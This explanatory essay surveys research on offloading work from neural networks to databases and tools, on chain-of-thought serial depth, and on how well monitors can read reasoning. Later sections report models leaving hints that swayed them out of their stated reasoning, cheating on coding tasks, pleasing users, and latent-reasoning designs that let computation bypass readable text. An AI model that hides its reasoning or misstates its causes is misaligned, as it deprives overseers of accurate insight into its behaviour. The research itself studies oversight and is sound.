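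To test the theory, Houliston and colleagues trained small transformers, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest one that recalled 95% of the facts. Without a database, models needed about 8 parameters for each extra fact, or roughly one per bit. With a database, the required size stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. Models trained on fewer facts than that memorised them even though they could have looked them up, and they failed on new databases. Models trained on more facts learned to write queries and could use databases they had never seen.

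The models without a database needed fewer parameters when the facts followed a pattern, such as when members of a family shared a birthplace and an occupation. A network can store patterns compactly, so moving such facts to a database saves fewer parameters. In a related result, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that across 38 existing language models, recall without lookup improves with the model's size and with how often its training data covered the topic.

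Adding facts to a finished model is harder still. When Houliston and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to memorise large sets of facts, the models got worse at choosing sensible endings for short passages, and the smaller ones declined most. Training models to query a database instead took fewer than 20 steps and left this ability almost unchanged. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on one statement of a new fact could recite it but often couldn't apply it or combine it with other facts. More varied examples helped, but eight times as much training didn't.

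### Language models that keep their facts outside

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained language models from the start to look facts up. Another language model marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and inserted a lookup before each one. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, a lookup for "Napoleon, birth date" comes just before the date. The 54.6 million facts collected this way went into a database. During training, the model wasn't scored on predicting the values that lookups returned, so training didn't push it to memorise them.

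The table gives percentage scores for the largest of these models, which has 382 million parameters, and for some ordinary models. FactScore is the share of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model fills in the missing word in a short factual statement, and in PopQA, it answers questions about little-known subjects.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
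|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Same size, trained to use the database | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same model with the database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | not given |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

On the first two tests, the small model with a database came close to an ordinary model 18 times its size, and it did much better on little-known subjects. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because those models learned from the same Wikipedia text, while the Llama models learned from a much broader collection. Models with and without the database performed about equally on five tests of language understanding, so the database did not reduce general ability. But all these models are tiny by current standards, and about two thirds of the statements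 in the small model's biographies still lacked support. Zhao and colleagues note that the database contains errors and that a lookup can return the wrong entry, though people can trace such mistakes.

Deleting a fact is simple in this design. In a standard test with 200 fictional authors, the researchers removed the database entries for 5% of the data. The model's answers became statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never learned that material, and its other abilities were unharmed. In contrast, a leading method that makes a model forget by retraining its weights damaged the model's general performance. Changing a fact should work the same way as deleting one. Someone could change the penguins' home from Antarctica to Canada by editing one row, as in the imaginary chatbot written in tidy Python, but they would have to edit the row for emperor penguins separately.

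The third row of the table weakens this result somewhat. With the database switched off, the model still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Its weights evidently still held some facts, or at least enough patterns to guess them. Deleting a fact from the database therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can no longer produce it.

### Calculations too long to write out

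Tools can also do long calculations for a model. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a language model turn mathematical word problems into short Python programs, which an interpreter then ran. Models at the time often broke a problem into the right steps but got the arithmetic wrong. With the interpreter, OpenAI's Codex scored 15 percentage points higher on a standard set of problems than PaLM, which wrote out its reasoning in words. PaLM was a much larger model, with 540 billion parameters.

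In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) argue that tools expand what a model can do with a fixed number of tokens. To check every number up to 10 million, a model can write a loop of a few dozen tokens, but checking each number in words would take many millions. They prove more generally that, for any token limit, there is some problem size at which a model can't write out every step of a given method but can still write a program that carries it out.

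The proof fixes the limit first and then chooses the problem, so it doesn't show that tools help with problems of ordinary size. It also applies only to particular methods, and a model without tools may be able to reach the same answer another way. For example, it can't add up the numbers from 1 to 10 million one by one, but it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2. A system with little compute would be expected to learn such shortcuts, and the theorem doesn't rule them out.

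Counting operations instead of tokens makes the case for tools stronger. At GPT-3's 350 billion operations per token, a 50-token program takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations to write. If each of the 10 million checks takes 1,000 operations, running the program adds only 10<sup>10</sup>, which is less than the network uses for one token. If the network wrote out the checks itself at ten tokens each, it would use 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about 2 million times as many as writing and running the program.

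Lin and Xu also trained a model with 8 billion parameters to use Python and tested it on 512 hard competition problems, with 256 attempts at each. Only the model with Python solved 15.4% of the problems, and only the text-only model solved another 1.8%. The text-only model seems to have been the original version without the extra training, which may explain part of the difference. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the model with Python did about 9 percentage points better. The network often used mathematical reasoning to find an idea that turned the problem into a search the interpreter could run, or wrote short programs to test a guess.

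### Measurements from 2026

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 combinatorial puzzles, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Models with tools could run Python and SAT solvers up to eight times per puzzle. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each of five models solved.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
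|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 |

Every model had the same solver, so the differences in the last column come from how well each model translated the puzzle and used its eight turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably gained so much because it ran without the extended reasoning that some models write out before answering. Allowing four turns instead of eight lowered some models' scores by up to 37 points.

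These gains don't show that tools save compute, because Pati and colleagues did not hold compute equal. They report that in earlier mathematics tests, access to code roughly doubled accuracy but raised the cost several times over. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), access to mathematical software multiplied the tokens used per problem by 4.5 to 99, though the largest multiples came from models that wrote very little without tools. The best open models with the software matched the best closed models without it. Token counts may understate the compute used, since the model also has to process whatever a tool returns. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that long tool responses over many rounds noticeably reduce efficiency.

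Other comparisons are more favourable, but the results depend on the model and the task. According to *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), tools cut the number of tokens one coding model used on mathematics by 43% and raised its accuracy by about 10 points. Another model gained 4 points with almost the same number of tokens. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) reports that tools could shorten the reasoning on mathematical tasks but improved accuracy little or not at all. For agents that work with images as well as text, *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) finds no consistent increase in problems solved and no reliable reduction in tokens.

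*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) reports a more controlled test, which measures accuracy, not cost. Each problem has a hidden formula with many terms, whose sum is recorded only as odd (1) or even (0). The model receives the terms found so far and some examples, and has to find the next term. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each example and remove that contribution. For instance, if they contribute 1 and the recorded total is 0, the new term must be 1.

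The question contains all the information needed to answer it, and a short program can find the answer quickly. Without tools, the accuracy of both large and small models collapsed as the number of known terms grew, but it did not collapse when the models could write and run code. This is good evidence that a tool can replace computation that a network does badly, at least on an artificial task that a few lines of code can solve exactly.

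### What stays in the network

The network still determines whether to call a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested models that could use a calculator or a web search and found that they made better choices about when to call them if helped by a small classifier trained on the models' internal numbers. The networks therefore did not fully use the information they contained about when to call a tool. A log of calls doesn't show that information, or the cases where a model relied on its weights for a fact it should have looked up.

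The network also writes the query. If 12 of the 386 crates are empty and the model still writes "4729*386", the calculator will give an exact answer to the wrong question. A SAT solver can likewise return a provably correct solution to a puzzle that the model mistranslated. People can check a one-line call against the question in seconds, but checking a long program takes much more work.

The network then has to use what comes back, which is easy for a single number but hard for many documents. The first version of *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao et al., 2025) also tested a small ordinary model that received four Wikipedia articles with each question. Such models often made poor use of the articles, and irrelevant text could distract them. No exact tool can judge which text is relevant. A lawyer who searches for "negligence" may get 400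 cases, and no written rule determines which of them matter to a particular dispute. Good search engines rely on learned models to rank results by relevance.

Some tools are themselves opaque. Even the readable database of Zhao and colleagues depends on neural networks, because language models extracted its facts and a small network matches each query to the nearest entry. An assistant may also call another language model as a tool. The log then shows the input and output, but not why the model produced that output. Using a tool correctly also doesn't prevent errors caused by the tool itself. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) reports one task in which a model made every call correctly, and all its remaining errors came from the tool.

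It is hard to say what fraction of a language model could be replaced by tools. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* divides a model's parameters into those for facts, those for skills such as reasoning and tool use, and those for language, but training mixes all of these in the same weights. So far, the work moved out of the network is mainly storing arbitrary facts, exact calculation and search within precisely stated problems. People already had readable methods for these, so the opacity of a network that does them internally is unnecessary. Understanding a request, choosing a method and judging what is relevant have stayed in the network, and these abilities let one system handle tasks nobody planned for. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining their approach with research into the insides of networks, but have not tested whether a network that stores fewer facts is easier to read.

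## Reasoning written out in words

Even when a model uses tools, abilities such as choosing a method stay inside the network, but the model can do some of that work in words. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A limit on compute may favour transparency here, because one pass through a transformer allows only a fixed number of operations in sequence. A model that needs a longer calculation therefore has to write part of it down, where people can read it.

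### Why long calculations need written steps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a model has to read a list of swaps and give the final order. If the list begins with swaps of places 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, the order changes from ABCDE to BACDE, then BECDA, then CEBDA. The same swaps in a different sequence can give a different result, so the model can't just count how often each swap occurs.

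A transformer works on the whole list at once, layer by layer. Each layer can use results from the layer below, but no result can go back down. A network with 96 layers therefore does 96 rounds of work, whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand. Writing text gets around this limit because each new token becomes input for the next pass, which starts again at the bottom layer. Tool call results return the same way. A model that writes down the new order after each swap only has to apply one swap to the last order it wrote.

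*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much the written steps add. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what circuits of a fixed depth can compute, which probably excludes tracking the cups |
| About log n | About 10 | At most slightly more; it probably still can't tell whether one-way roads lead from one town to another |
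| About n | 1,000 | Any task that requires remembering only which of a fixed number of states applies, such as the order of the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n<sup>2</sup> | Exactly the problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results are proved by constructing a transformer that writes one token for each step of a simple computer and uses attention to look up what the computer last stored in each memory cell. This shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. The negative results depend on unproved conjectures, though not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For the cups, the conjecture is that circuits of fixed depth can't do everything that circuits of slowly growing depth can. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also uses rearrangements of five items as an example,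 because theorists widely believe that they are too hard for circuits of fixed depth.

These limits apply as the input grows without end, and inputs in practice can be too short to reach them. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, so in principle 96 layers are plenty for any list a person would write. For some other problems, such as following an arbitrary program step by step, nobody knows a comparable shortcut.

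Experiments suggest that trained networks do run into the limit. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five items. With written steps, the networks answered correctly at every length. When the researchers erased the steps before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance, which is 1 in 60 for this task. Networks trained without written steps did well on short lists but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers handled longer lists before failing.

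They also tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. A finished chain usually has a sentence that contains the answer, and the model only has to find it. So these models need the text, but the test doesn't show that each sentence records a real step. The theorems in the paper don't require the text to be readable either.

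### How much reasoning can stay hidden

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turned the argument into a number that developers can calculate for a given design. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of simple operations between one readable point and the next. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

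In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output, the first layer multiplies and then adjusts the result, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and adjusts the sum, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9. This total is only an upper bound, because a different circuit might compute the same function with less depth, and finding the shallowest one is generally infeasible.

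For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log<sub>2</sub> T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds only 20, and at the model's maximum length the bound is 11,662. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the whole calculation can be about 1,000 times as deep, but no hidden stretch of it can exceed the bound.

Making ordinary transformers bigger doesn't change this much. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, a width of d and a text of S tokens:

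depth ≈ L × (4 log<sub>2</sub> d + log<sub>2</sub> S + 17), with each logarithm rounded up

For a network of GPT-3's dimensions, this gives a depth of about 8,000. Doubling the width would roughly quadruple the number of parameters but add less than 5% to the depth. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that writes out a chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000, and they found little growth in depth in recent years. Developers have mostly made calculations longer by having models write more.

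Other designs can raise the bound. If a model passes hidden vectors instead of words from one step to the next, 1,000 steps multiply the bound by about 1,000. If a model can store unreadable notes and build on them in later conversations, the size of the network sets no bound. For text diffusion models, which revise a whole text over several passes, the bound stays at the depth of a single pass if people can read the intermediate drafts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that one such model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought.

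The measure covers how long a hidden calculation can be, but not how much work a wide network does in parallel. It also depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues treat a model's written steps as readable if the model first learned to imitate human text or similar material, even if later training garbles the steps. They use this rule so that developers can calculate the depth before training starts. A model with low depth must therefore write out its long calculations, but people may not be able to follow what it writes.

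### Whether the words match the computation

A common test of whether written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer, is to add a hint such as "I think the answer is A" to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to two open models on four sets of reasoning problems. The models credited the hint in 45% to 76% of the cases where it had changed their answer. These figures are approximate because the researchers identified such credit by searching for certain words, but the models often left out a decisive reason.

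OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is more encouraging. It measures how well one AI model, acting as a monitor, can predict facts about another's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint or cheated on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. They did very badly on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user.

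The serial argument may explain part of this pattern. A model has to write down a calculation too long for one pass, but accepting a suggested answer takes hardly any calculation, so the model can do it without writing it down. If so, written steps will be more reliable as a record of long derivations than of biases and motives.

### The price in accuracy

Training can make written reasoning harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

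The researchers then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions. They rewarded the large model for solutions that were both correct and convincing to the verifier. They also had the large model write convincing wrong solutions, and trained the verifier to reject them. After several rounds, people could judge the large model's honest solutions as well as they could before this training. The model had become considerably more accurate, but was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report it as a drop in accuracy from about 80% to 60%.

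A verifier with about a thousandth of the large model's compute worked well. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as big as the large model left solutions accurate but hard for people to read. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a model they trained in roughly Kirchner's way got only 22.3%. They didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. Writing a second solution to each problem also takes more compute at run time, and the translation can justify an answer without showing how the solver reached it.

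Sivakumaran and colleagues tried to make the original reasoning easier to follow. They cut off a model's reasoning a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and gave the first part to three other models to finish. They rewarded the first model when the others reached the same answer. By itself, this training made the model more likely to mention hints but less accurate, so they added separate training on correct answers, which they did not apply to the reasoning text.

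The combined method made the models more faithful, and usually more accurate, than they were originally. In seven of eight comparisons, though, they were less accurate than models trained only to be correct, and the average gap across all eight was about 1.3 points. That is a much smaller loss of accuracy than Kirchner and colleagues found, although the tasks and the definition of readable reasoning were different. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that researchers define legibility inconsistently, which makes such losses hard to compare.

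### The price in running compute

OpenAI's 2025 study also measured how much extra compute monitorable reasoning takes. OpenAI trained a series of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave them the same further training on mathematics, science and code. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which determine how much the model writes before answering, and compared how well monitors performed on equally capable models.

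A smaller model that wrote out more reasoning could match the capability of a larger model that wrote out less, and monitors could predict the smaller model's behaviour better. This makes sense because a smaller network can do less within each pass, so it has to put more of the work into words. But the smaller model needed more total compute to run, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

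The size of the tax depends on the models and on how much each one writes. For example, a model a tenth of the size that writes 20 times as many tokens uses about twice the running compute. It probably also takes longer to answer, because it has to write its tokens one after another, and OpenAI left this delay out of the comparison. But the smaller model takes less compute to train. A company could instead use the extra running compute to have the large model write more, which gives slightly better answers than the small model but makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

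OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. The direction of the trend supports a moderate version of the claim about opacity. When compute for running models is limited, a builder has a reason to choose the larger model that writes less, even though a more readable model is equally capable.

The study also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. This doesn't contradict Kirchner and colleagues, who tested whether a hurried person could find a mistake in a solution. An AI monitor may be able to tell that a model used a hint even if the text would tire a human reader.

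### Designs that reason without words

Words can carry much less information than the hidden states they are chosen from. GPT-3 chooses each token from about 50,000 possibilities, so a token carries at most 16 bits. The model chooses it using a hidden state of 12,288 numbers, which is nearly 200,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The model then discards this state. Later passes can still use stored results from the layers below, but only the token goes back to the bottom layer for further processing.

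*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input without choosing a word. One hidden state can represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them together instead of committing to one. Coconut beat written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search, and offered a better balance between accuracy and efficiency.

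Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, run the same block of layers several times before choosing a token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports that extra loops dramatically improved its model's performance on reasoning tasks, though it calls the model a proof of concept. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), that model has 3.5 billion parameters and can run up to 50 loops, which uses about as much compute as a model with 50 billion parameters. Looping therefore saves parameters and written text, but not necessarily operations. Each loop also adds delay and, with the usual way of storing earlier work, requires more memory.

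*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft researchers, describes a model that still writes ordinary words, but each new input combines the last word with the last hidden state. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token when the model runs. A version with 1 billion parameters matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and it often wrote shorter reasoning. The saving in training compute is smaller than the difference in text suggests, because some training batches need more than one pass. In one schedule, a quarter of the batches needed two or three passes, which adds about 28% to the total number of passes.

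Each token still takes one pass through the layers, so the total depth of the calculation is no greater than before. But a long calculation can now run alongside the text through a channel that people can't read. Someone who read every word could miss such a calculation entirely, so the serial argument for transparency would fail even though the model still writes its steps.

### Whether leading models use them

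At least one leading model uses a limited form of hidden reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that the technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, explains that part of the model uses recurrent depth, which can reduce the computing power each request needs. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible.

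Astra still writes a chain of thought, and its hidden computation seems far shallower than it could be if the model passed hidden vectors from token to token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's other recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

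OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the decline the looped layers caused. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed significantly, while Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on such changes.

One such reason is that stronger models need fewer written steps for the same task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can complete about half of the tasks that take a person somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because existing tests contain too few long tasks. But if it is even approximately right, we can no longer infer from the serial argument that a model will write out its reasoning on a problem that takes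 a person 15 minutes.
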